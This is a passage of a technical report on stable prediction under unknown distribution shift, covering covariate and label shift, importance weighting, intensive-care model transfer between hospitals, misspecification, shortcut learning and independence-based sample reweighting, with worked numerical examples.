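# Stable prediction when the test distribution is unknown: sample reweighting, balancing and their limits

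## The problem and the information each method needs

In statistics and machine learning, stable prediction means training a model on data from one setting so that its predictions stay accurate in other settings that are unknown beforehand. Standard theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, but often they don't. Hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping, next year's borrowers will differ from last year's, and the developer usually has to finish the model before seeing any of them. Some methods try to prepare for these differences using only the training data. They reweight the training samples to make the inputs independent of one another, balance groups and classes, or train against the worst distribution in some set. Because these methods use no test data, each relies on an assumption instead, and how well it works depends heavily on whether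 that assumption is true.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of intensive-care models moved between a university hospital in Dresden and MIMIC-IV, a public database of American intensive-care records. The models were scored by AUROC, which for deaths is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect). The best mortality models scored just under 90 on data from the source they were trained on. Moving a model from Dresden to MIMIC-IV lowered its score by 6 to 12 points relative to local performance, depending on the type of model, and the reverse move lowered it by about the same amount. For length of stay, the loss was 15 to 20 points from MIMIC-IV to Dresden and 1 to 9 points from Dresden to MIMIC-IV.

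Some inputs had a similar relationship with mortality in both datasets. For example, the risk of death was lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats a minute and rose on either side. The relationship differed for the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes. Models from MIMIC-IV linked low values to higher mortality, while models from Dresden linked them to lower mortality, probably because the two hospitals record patients without a ventilator differently. Albumin, a blood protein, is a more worrying example. Its link with mortality also pointed in opposite directions, but its values had much the same distribution in both datasets, so comparing the distributions alone would not have revealed the problem.

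A prediction model can lose accuracy even when it moves between hospitals in the same country. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) compares models from three Dutch intensive-care units that predict readmission or death within a week of discharge. On patients of Amsterdam University Medical Center, the local model scored 76.5 and a model from Maasstad hospital in Rotterdam scored 69.7. Maasstad performs no cardiac surgery, and its model put the average risk of Amsterdam's cardiac-surgery patients at 6.0% when the true rate was 2.2%. The lack of such patients at Maasstad cannot be the whole explanation, because the model from OLVG, which performs plenty of cardiac surgery, predicted 8.5% for the same patients. Among all other patients, the Maasstad and OLVG models lost only one or two points.

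### Kinds of shift

Write $X$ for the inputs, such as a patient's age and blood values, and $Y$ for the outcome. An *environment* is one joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$: one hospital, one state, one year. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), takes $n$ examples from the training environment and picks the model $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

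where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. Every patient in Dresden counts equally towards Dresden's model. For a fixed model, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss in the environment that supplied the sample. It carries no such guarantee for any other.

Environments can differ in several ways, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two of them. Under *covariate shift*, the training and test distributions of the inputs differ, $p_{tr}(x)\neq p_{te}(x)$, but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a second hospital may admit older patients, but a patient of a given age and condition has the same risk at either hospital.

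Under *label shift*, which Kimura and Hino call target shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes but $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. Suppose that in every season, 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of having it. If 30% of patients have influenza, that chance rises to 77%. Label shift therefore generally changes $p(y\mid x)$ too, and methods for covariate shift will not correct for that change.

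The third possibility is a direct *change in $Y$ given $X$*, also called concept shift. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses that term only when the distribution of the inputs does not change, and albumin in Dresden and MIMIC-IV looks close to such a case. For the oxygen readings, both the input distribution and the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ differ, which is probably more common in practice.

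*Misspecification* means that the chosen family of models does not contain the true relation between inputs and outcome. It is a problem with the model and exists with or without a shift. For example, a logistic regression with a single coefficient for heart rate can only represent a risk that always rises or always falls as heart rate increases. If the true risk is lowest at 75 beats a minute, the model will be wrong at some heart rates whatever the coefficient. How much a covariate shift hurts depends largely on misspecification, as the next section explains.

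### Importance weighting and its missing term

For pure covariate shift an exact correction exists, provided that the test distribution is known. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, developed it for situations such as sample surveys, where the people in the sample differ from the population. The correction rests on an identity:

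$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{te}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big] &= \int \ell(f(x),y)\,p_{te}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy\\
&= \int \frac{p_{te}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p_{tr}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{tr}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{te}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, $p(y\mid x)$ has no subscript because it is the same in both environments under the covariate-shift assumption. The second line follows from multiplying and dividing by $p_{tr}(x)$, and the third is the same quantity written as an average over the training distribution. With enough data, minimising the weighted training loss therefore amounts to minimising the loss in the test environment.

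Suppose 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, while the test hospital has half of each. The weights are $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for the young and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for the old. A model that errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old has an average training error of 8%. The weighted average error is $0.8\times0.625\times5\%+0.2\times2.5\times20\%=12.5\%$, which equals the model's error in the test hospital.

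The division in the second line requires $p_{tr}(x)$ to be positive wherever $p_{te}(x)$ is. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on prediction sets under covariate shift, states this as a condition for the ratio to exist. Maasstad's data do not meet it for cardiac surgery, because Maasstad never treated those patients, and reweighting the patients it did treat cannot make up for the missing ones.

Shimodaira also showed that the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified and the sample is large, and that equal weights are best when the model is correctly specified. For moderate samples, the best weights are somewhere in between. Kimura and Hino add that the full ratio can be numerically unstable, and describe a compromise, also due to Shimodaira, that raises the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training, and $\lambda=1$ gives full importance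 weighting.

The ratio $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$ cannot be computed in this problem because its numerator is unknown. The training sample carries information about $p_{tr}(x)$ and the losses, but none about the patients at the next hospital. Of the many ways to estimate the ratio, even the crudest, which picks weights so that the weighted training mean of the inputs equals the test mean, needs the test mean. One could guess $p_{te}$, but a wrong guess would give weights that correct for the wrong distribution. The weights for label shift, $p_{te}(y)/p_{tr}(y)$, also require test information. One standard estimator infers them from a classifier's average output on unlabelled test inputs.

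### What each approach must be given

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) classifies learning problems by the data they require, and the table below extends this scheme to the methods relevant here.

| Approach | Training data | Test data | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting, domain adaptation | labelled sample from one or more environments | unlabelled inputs | something links the two environments, such as a fixed $p(y\mid x)$ |
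| Invariant prediction, domain generalisation | labelled samples from several environments | none | what holds across the training environments holds in new ones |
| Balancing of known groups | one labelled sample, with a group label on each example | none | the groups capture the shift that matters |
| Independence weights, worst-case training without groups | one labelled sample | none | stable variables exist among the inputs, or the test distribution lies in a chosen set |

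*Domain adaptation* methods use unlabelled inputs from the test environment. A hospital about to buy a model can supply these from its own records, but a developer cannot supply them for a model that will be used in a hundred hospitals or on next winter's patients.

*Invariant prediction* and *domain generalisation* need no test inputs, but they do need labelled data from several environments, and they look for relations that hold in all of them. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, object that such methods depend on how diverse those environments are and cannot handle a shift that is absent from the training data. They add that the computation for most of these methods can grow exponentially with the number of input variables in the worst case. The first objection seems right. If two training hospitals share a recording habit, comparing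 them will not reveal that the habit varies elsewhere. But a single training environment shows no shift between environments, so the objection applies even more strongly to anyone who has only one. They have to rely on an assumption in place of the comparison.

Group labels fall between these cases. A *group* is a subset of the data defined by the outcome label and some further attribute, for example pictures of waterbirds taken on land. With such labels, one can give rare combinations more weight without assuming anything about the test distribution as a whole. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that somebody must often know already which feature is misleading, and that papers using group labels seldom make clear how anyone would obtain them. The misleading feature is easy to name in the waterbird example, but finding it in the albumin example took a comparison of two hospitals.

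When only one ordinary labelled sample is available, computer vision researchers call the problem single-source domain generalisation (*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, 2021). Resampling can still imitate some shifts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds synthetic environments from subsets of the training data, but these cover only the shifts that selecting from existing examples can produce. From here on, this report covers the methods in the last two rows of the table.

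Information about the test data can also enter through tuning. Almost every method has settings to tune, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that choosing them is itself a learning problem that needs assumptions about the test environment. A researcher who picks the settings that score best on the test hospital has used labelled test data, even if the method is described as needing none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat a method without a stated rule for choosing its settings as incomplete.

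### The stable prediction problem

Kuang and colleagues gave the one-sample case its formal statement. For a model and a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, let $Error(D^e)$ be the model's error on the data from environment $e$. They define

$$Average\_Error=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}Error(D^e),$$

$$Stability\_Error=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|-1}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\big(Error(D^e)-Average\_Error\big)^2}.$$

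These are the mean and the standard deviation of the error over environments. The task is to learn, from a single training environment, a model for which both are small.

A useful model needs both a low average error and a low Stability_Error, which is the standard deviation of its error across environments. Three hypothetical models tested in four hospitals show why. The first errs on 10, 12, 11 and 11% of patients, for an average of 11% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The second errs on 5, 6, 5 and 20%. Its average is lower, at 9%, but its standard deviation is 7.3 points because it does much worse in the fourth hospital. The third predicts by coin toss and errs on 50% of patients in every hospital, so its Stability_Error is zero, the best possible value, even though its predictions are useless.

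The relative weight of the two measures is a choice. Kuang and colleagues tune their method by minimising Average_Error plus five times Stability_Error on validation sets made by resampling the training data unevenly. On this combined measure, the first model scores about 15, the second 46 and the coin 50. With a factor of six instead of five, the coin would score better than the second model.

Even a perfect model is unlikely to reach a Stability_Error of zero, because some of the spread in error comes from differences between the hospitals' patients. Outcomes are harder to predict at a hospital full of borderline patients than at one full of clear cases, even for someone who knows every patient's true risk.

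To make the task solvable, Kuang and colleagues assume that the inputs divide into two parts, $X=\{S,V\}$, such that in every environment $e$

$$P(Y^e=y\mid S^e=s,\,V^e=v)=P(Y^e=y\mid S^e=s)=P(y\mid s).$$

The *stable variables* $S$ are enough to determine the expected outcome, and they do so in the same way in every environment. The *unstable variables* $V$, which Kuang and colleagues call noisy features, are the remaining inputs. They may be correlated with $S$ or $Y$, and those correlations may change between environments. The analyst does not need to know which inputs are stable.

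The assumption allows albumin to be associated with survival in one hospital and with death in another, as long as the other recorded inputs account for the whole difference. Two patients with identical records must still have the same risk, whichever hospital they are in. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that confounding factors specific to each dataset explain the albumin reversal. If those factors are missing from the records, the assumption fails, and weighting the recorded inputs is not guaranteed to fix the problem.

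The assumption also makes $p(y\mid x)$ the same in every environment, so stable prediction is a case of covariate shift in which the test distribution is unknown, with the added claim that part of $X$ is not needed for prediction. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that learning $p(y\mid x)$ accurately once would be enough, and that ordinary regression can do this with few inputs and plenty of data. Their concern is with many inputs and limited data, where a fitted model uses $V$ to compensate for what it gets wrong about $S$.

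### From balancing treatments to balancing inputs

The idea of using weights against this comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments. Suppose that doctors give a drug mostly to old patients: of 100 people who take it 75 are old, and of 100 who don't, 25 are. A plain comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. *Covariate balancing* removes the difference in age by weighting. If each old patient on the drug counts for 4/3 and each young one for 4, and the weights for the untreated run the other way round, both groups become half old and half young. These weights are the inverse of each person's probability of receiving the treatment they got. Other methods skip the probabilities and search for the weights directly, by minimising the gap between the weighted averages of the covariates $X$ in the treated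 group $G_1$ and the untreated group $G_0$:

$$\min_{w}\ \big\|m_1(w)-m_0(w)\big\|^2,\qquad m_g(w)=\sum_{k\in G_g}w_k\,X_k\Big/\sum_{k\in G_g}w_k .$$

The weights in this formula depend only on the data at hand, not on the test distribution, which makes the technique attractive for prediction. An unstable variable misleads a model much as age misleads the drug comparison, because the variable is credited with the effect of something it happens to accompany. In causal inference the analyst knows which variable is the treatment, but a prediction problem may have hundreds of inputs and no known treatment. Stable learning therefore treats each input in turn as the treatment and all the others as covariates, and looks for a single set of weights that balances them all, according to *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024). By 2019 the link between the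 two fields was established enough for an ICML tutorial, *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*.

"Causal" has a looser meaning when the goal is prediction. Kuang and colleagues use the word for their stable variables but allow that "structural" might fit better in some applications, such as recognizing cats by their ears, noses and whiskers. Whiskers do not cause an animal to be a cat, but a predictor can rely on them because they go with cats wherever the photograph is taken.

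## Why a change in the inputs can spoil a model

If the same patient has the same risk in every hospital, a model that has learned those risks should predict as well as possible in all of them, even if the mix of patients differs. So it isn't obvious why covariate shift should hurt a model.

For squared error this intuition is correct, and the proof is short. Write $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ for the true average outcome at input $x$. For any model $f$ and any environment $e$,

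$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(X)-f^*(X))^2\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because $Y-f^*(X)$ averages to zero at every $x$. The first term on the right is noise that no model can remove. The second is never negative, and it is zero when $f=f^*$. So $f^*$ is the best prediction at each input, and changing how often each input occurs cannot make another prediction better. Tian (2024) makes the same argument in *Lecture 3* for models that predict probabilities. At every input, the expected log-likelihood of the true conditional distribution exceeds that of any other by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two (a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative). Averaging over inputs preserves that ranking.

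A new environment may be noisier, which makes every model less accurate. Otherwise, a model loses accuracy only because it differs from $f^*$ at inputs that have become more common. It differs either because its model family does not contain $f^*$ or because there were too few training data to find it.

### When the family contains the true relation

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, explain why equal weights were best for correctly specified models in Shimodaira's large-sample analysis. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. With enough data, it arrives at the member of the model family closest to the truth on the training inputs. If the family contains the truth, that member is the truth itself, wherever the inputs lie. If the truth is a curve and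 the family contains only straight lines, the closest line depends on the inputs, and density-ratio weights are needed to find the line closest to the truth on the test inputs.

With a moderate sample size, full weighting is risky because a few training points with very large ratios can dominate the fit, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira chose the weights for such samples by minimising an estimate of the expected loss.

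Shimodaira's proof for correctly specified models left two gaps. It applied only in the limit of large samples, and it compared equal weights only with other ways of weighting the likelihood. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, closed both. They proved that plain maximum likelihood, which is ordinary training with the negative log-likelihood as its loss, has an excess test loss of order

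$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information under the training and test inputs. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how imprecisely the training data determine the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much an error in each parameter costs on the test inputs. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it uses the test distribution.

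In a linear regression with ten independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, the trace equals $\|\alpha\|^2+10$ if the means move by a vector $\alpha$ and the variances stay the same. The trace is 10 without a shift and 100 if all ten means move by three standard deviations, so the model then needs about ten times as much data for the same excess loss. The excess loss still goes to zero as the training set grows.

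Ge and colleagues' guarantee for maximum likelihood requires a model family that has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true distribution of $Y$ given $X$. The training loss must be smooth and have a single minimum, and the Fisher information must be invertible, which in linear regression rules out inputs that are exact combinations of one another. The sample must also exceed a threshold that depends on the shift. In the example with ten inputs, the threshold is 40 without a shift and about 1,000 with it, up to constants and logarithms. They also show that if the family does not contain the true distribution, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong model, while density-ratio weighting converges to the best one for the test inputs. Their guarantee for weighting requires a bounded density ratio, and they prove weighting optimal only for specially constructed cases.

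Most later extensions again use information about the test distribution. In *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study linear regression with a very large number of inputs, where accepting some bias to reduce variance lowers the overall error. The best estimator is a linear transformation of the best estimator for the training distribution, but computing the transformation requires the covariance matrix of the test inputs. They also give conditions under which stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm for large models, is close to optimal without using that matrix.

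Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, combine density-ratio weights with a preliminary regression model. Their bound contains the product of the two errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small. The method needs unlabelled test inputs, and its guarantees assume a correctly specified model. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, drop the assumption of correct specification. They derive learning rates for kernel methods, which build flexible functions out of similarities between inputs, and also use density ratios as weights. A developer with no test data can use the result of Ge and colleagues, but only if the model family is correctly specified.

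### A small example of a wrong family

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half each, and let

$$Y=S_1+S_2+S_1S_2.$$

A third input, $V$, does not affect $Y$. In 90% of training cases $V$ equals $S_1S_2$, and in the other 10% it has the opposite sign, whatever the values of $S_1$ and $S_2$. $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the stable variables and $V$ is unstable. Since $S_1$ and $S_2$ completely determine $Y$, a change in how often $V$ equals their product is a pure covariate shift.

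Now fit a linear model in $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$. It has no product term, so it is misspecified. All three inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated with one another, because a product of two independent fair signs is uncorrelated with either sign. Least squares therefore gives each input a coefficient equal to its covariance with $Y$. For $S_1$ and $S_2$ that is 1, and for $V$ it is

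$$\mathbb{E}[VY]=\mathbb{E}[V S_1S_2]=0.9-0.1=0.8.$$

The prediction error is $S_1S_2-0.8V$. Its size is 0.2 when $V$ agrees with the product and 1.8 when it doesn't, so in an environment where they agree with probability $q$ the mean squared error is

$$0.04\,q+3.24\,(1-q)=3.24-3.2\,q.$$

A linear model without $V$ always misses the product, which has size 1, so its error is 1 in every environment.

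| How often $V$ equals $S_1S_2$ | Linear model with $V$ | Linear model without $V$ | Model with the product added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.92 | 1 | 0 |

Including $V$ is better only while the agreement exceeds 70%. A developer should keep $V$ if they expect the agreement to stay at 80% or above, and leave it out if they expect a reversal.

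If the developer knew that the agreement in the test environment was 10%, importance weighting would give the agreeing cases a weight of $0.1/0.9=1/9$ and the disagreeing cases a weight of 9. The coefficient of $V$ would become $-0.8$ and the test error 0.36, but the error in the original environment would rise to 2.92. The best coefficient is $2q-1$, so each environment has its own best linear model. When $q$ could be anything, a coefficient $b$ has a worst-case error of $(1+|b|)^2$, which is smallest at $b=0$. Weights that make the inputs independent also make the coefficient zero, as the next section shows.

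The model in the last column of the table needs no weights. It includes $S_1S_2$ as a further input, and least squares gives $S_1S_2$ a coefficient of 1 and $V$ a coefficient of 0. The model then equals $f^*$, so the shift does no harm.

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, give the general version of what goes wrong. Suppose that

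$$Y=S\beta_S+g(S)+V\beta_V+\varepsilon,\qquad \beta_V=0,$$

where $g(S)$ collects the nonlinear terms and interactions that the analyst leaves out. Ordinary least squares then gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat\beta_V=\beta_V&+\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i V_i^{\top}V_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i V_i^{\top}g(S_i)\Big)\\
&+\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i V_i^{\top}V_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i V_i^{\top}S_i\Big)\big(\beta_S-\hat\beta_S\big).
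\end{aligned}
$$

The term with $g$ comes from the correlation between the unstable variables and what the model omits. In the three-variable example, its two factors are close to 1 and 0.8 in a large sample. The term on the last line passes errors in the coefficients of $S$ on to those of $V$ whenever $S$ and $V$ are correlated. A matching formula for $\hat\beta_S$ passes errors the other way. Both correlations may be different in the next environment, and the predictions are then inaccurate. Kuang and colleagues assume here that the data include every stable variable.

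### Correlated inputs magnify small errors

The omitted term in the example was as large as the other two. A much smaller misspecification can do similar damage if the inputs are nearly redundant. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, write the outcome as

$$y=x^{\top}\bar\beta+\bar\beta_0+b(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad |b(x)|\le\delta,$$

where $b(x)$ is the part that the linear model misses. A model with the coefficients $\bar\beta$ and $\bar\beta_0$ would differ from the true average outcome by at most $\delta$ at every input, and so in every environment. Least squares may not find it even with infinite data.

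To see why, let $\tilde x$ and $\tilde b$ be $x$ and $b(x)$ minus their means, let $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\tilde x\tilde x^{\top}]$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and let $\gamma^2$ be its smallest eigenvalue. The least-squares slopes differ from the slopes in $\bar\beta$ by

$$\Delta=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde x\,\tilde b],$$

which is the result of regressing the misspecification on the inputs. The fitted values of a regression cannot have a larger mean square than the quantity it fits, so

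$$\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2\;\le\;\Delta^{\top}\Sigma\Delta\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde x^{\top}\Delta)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\tilde b^2]\;\le\;\delta^2,$$

and therefore $\|\Delta\|\le\delta/\gamma$. In the three-variable example, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and the slopes moved by 0.8.

With two standardised inputs whose correlation is 0.99, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1.99 and 0.01, so $\gamma=0.1$. A misspecification of only $\delta=0.1$ can move the vector of slopes by up to 1. In the worst case, one slope is 0.71 too high and the other 0.71 too low. These errors barely affect predictions in the training environment, because the two inputs almost always move together and the errors cancel. In an environment where the inputs are uncorrelated, the errors no longer cancel, and a typical prediction is off by about 1, ten times the original misspecification.

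More data does not reduce the $\delta/\gamma$ part of the error in the coefficients. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds a further error of order $\sigma/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, which collinearity also inflates but which shrinks as $n$ grows. However, $\delta/\gamma$ is only an upper limit. The damage here requires a misspecification that correlates with the small difference between the two inputs, and many do not.

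The same thing can happen outside linear models. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) consider a model family with a member that is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*$ at every input, and a test distribution whose density is at most $C$ times the training density everywhere. Even with infinite data, ordinary training can choose a model whose squared test error is almost $C\varepsilon^2$, although the member close to $f^*$ has a squared test error of at most $\varepsilon^2$.

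Suppose the family has two models. The first is off by 0.05 for every patient. The second is perfect for 99% of training patients and off by just under 0.5 for the remaining 1%. The first has a mean squared training error of 0.0025 and the second has slightly less, so ordinary training picks the second. If the next hospital treats only these rare patients, the second model's mean squared error there is nearly 0.25, a hundred times its training error.

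Amortila and colleagues propose a method that avoids this amplification without any test data. It solves

$$\min_{f}\max_{g}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\,\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big],$$

with $f$ and $g$ ranging over the same family. The method judges each candidate against every rival, and only on the samples where the two clearly disagree. In the hospital example, with a suitable $\tau$, those samples are the rare patients, so the second model can no longer make up for them with its perfect record elsewhere. The limiting test error is of order $\varepsilon^2$ whatever the value of $C$. This is a strong guarantee when some member of the family is close to the truth everywhere. In the three-variable example none is, because every linear model is off by at least 1 at some input, and the guarantee says very little.

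### Would a more flexible model be enough?

Adding one product term fixed the example, which suggests that developers should use richer models instead of weights. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) already report this criticism of importance weighting in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. Ge and colleagues similarly argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well-specified. The argument is right when the model family contains $f^*$ and there is enough data to find it, because there is then nothing for weights to correct.

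However, "approximately" is weaker than it sounds, because $\delta/\gamma$ and $C\varepsilon^2$ can both be large even when the misspecification is small. Flexible families can also be misspecified. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that a family of smooth functions does not contain functions with jumps, such as a risk that changes abruptly at the threshold for a treatment. They prove that a misspecified kernel method converges to a fit that depends on the sample weights, just as a misspecified straight line does. They also note that a larger model usually comes closer to the true function, which makes it less sensitive to the shift.

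The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The analyst in the example knew which product to add. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairwise products and 161,700 three-way ones, and a model that includes them all has to estimate all their coefficients. Sugiyama and colleagues reply to the criticism by arguing that a model that is too complex has a huge variance, so somebody has to choose one that is just complex enough. People usually do this by cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out training data. Under covariate shift those scores are biased, because they measure error on the training mix of inputs. A term that matters only for 1% of training patients will barely change the score, even if most patients at the next hospital are of that kind. Correcting the score requires density-ratio weights, which a developer without test data does not have.

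A model that includes the right term can still fail if the data cannot separate that term from its substitute. In a sample of 20 from the three-variable example, there is a 12% chance that $V$ equals $S_1S_2$ in every case. The two columns are then identical, and any split of the coefficient between them, including the correct one, fits the data perfectly. The solution with the smallest coefficients gives each column a coefficient of one half. Its error is 0.9 when the agreement between $V$ and $S_1S_2$ drops to 10%, hardly better than that of the linear model without $V$.

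Theory for flexible methods shows a similar dependence on rare inputs. Lee and Ma recount that kernel regression with well-chosen regularisation is optimal without weights when the true function is in the family and the density ratio is bounded. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, the optimality result applies to a version that reweights the samples with truncated ratios. So Ge and colleagues' conclusion that weights add nothing to a correct model does not fully carry over from families with a fixed number of parameters to very flexible ones.

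Finally, the training algorithm can cause failure, because several rules may fit the training data equally well and gradient descent tends to find some rather than others. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a task where the model family contains a perfect rule but ordinary training doesn't find it. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One input is $y$ itself, another is $10z$, and the remaining 298 are noise. The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ in 90% of training samples but only 10% of test samples. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 samples with the logistic loss classified every training sample correctly but fewer than 40% of the test samples. Using the input $y$ alone would have given 100%.

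This happens because, when a linear rule can separate the data perfectly, larger weights always reduce the logistic loss further. The weights therefore keep growing during training, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that puts every training sample at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut input contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the stable one, so using the shortcut keeps the weights small. The shortcut fails on the 100 or so training samples where $z$ and $y$ differ, and the classifier fits those with the help of the noise inputs. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable input when the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut's scale and the number of noise inputs are large enough. This can happen even with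 fewer parameters than samples. The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not cover this case, because the loss has no minimum.

To fix this, Puli and colleagues propose a loss that starts to rise again once a sample is too far on the correct side of the boundary, which pushes all samples towards the same margin. In the linear task with fewer inputs than samples, they proved that a classifier with equal margins uses only the stable input. Losses of this kind also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks. Ordinary least squares would also have found the right rule in the linear task, so the failure there comes from the logistic loss and can be fixed without a richer family of models or sample weights.

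Neural networks show a related preference for features that are easy to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of network training, the spurious feature is learned faster than the relevant one in the early stages. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) is closest to the three-variable example. Its correct label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which for signs amounts to their product, and a spurious feature correlates linearly with that label, as $V$ does. A two-layer network can represent the product, but during training the spurious feature eventually suppresses it. The main theorem guarantees this when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, so it doesn't show what a network would do with a $V$ that matches the label 90% of the time.

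## Reweighting samples to make the inputs independent

In the three-variable example, least squares relies on $V$ only because $V$ is linked to the omitted product $S_1S_2$. *Independence weights* are sample weights that remove such links by making the inputs independent of one another in the weighted training data.

### Why independence is enough

Write $\tilde P$ for probabilities in the weighted training data, and suppose that each sample's weight depends only on its inputs. The weights then change how often a combination of inputs occurs, but not the distribution of outcomes among the samples that share it. Under the stable-variable assumption, $\tilde P(y\mid s,v)$ therefore still equals $P(y\mid s)$. If the weights also make $S$ and $V$ independent, then

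$$\tilde P(y\mid v)=\sum_s \tilde P(y\mid s,v)\,\tilde P(s\mid v)=\sum_s P(y\mid s)\,\tilde P(s)=\tilde P(y).$$

The second step uses the stable-variable assumption for the first factor and independence for the second. The result does not depend on $v$, so $V$ carries no information about $Y$. Kuang and colleagues prove this as Proposition 4 of *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*.

The same reasoning without the sum gives $\tilde P(s,y\mid v)=\tilde P(s)\,P(y\mid s)$, so $V$ is independent of the pair $(S,Y)$ and cannot improve a prediction, even in combination with $S$. With enough data, a weighted linear regression gives $V$ a coefficient of zero, whether or not the true relation is linear.

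Their Proposition 3 shows that suitable weights exist. If there are $p$ binary inputs and all $2^p$ combinations appear in the data, we can give each sample with combination $x$ the weight $1/\hat P(x)$, where $\hat P(x)$ is the share of samples with that combination. Rarer combinations get larger weights, so every combination ends up with the same weighted share, $1/2^p$. Each input then equals 1 in half of the weighted data, and the inputs are mutually independent because $1/2^p$ is the product of $p$ halves.

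These weights turn every input into a fair coin. The alternative

$$w(x)=\frac{\hat P(x_1)\,\hat P(x_2)\cdots\hat P(x_p)}{\hat P(x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_p)}$$

leaves each input's own frequency as it was and removes only the dependence. The numerator is the *product of the marginals*, the share that combination $x$ would have if the inputs were independent.

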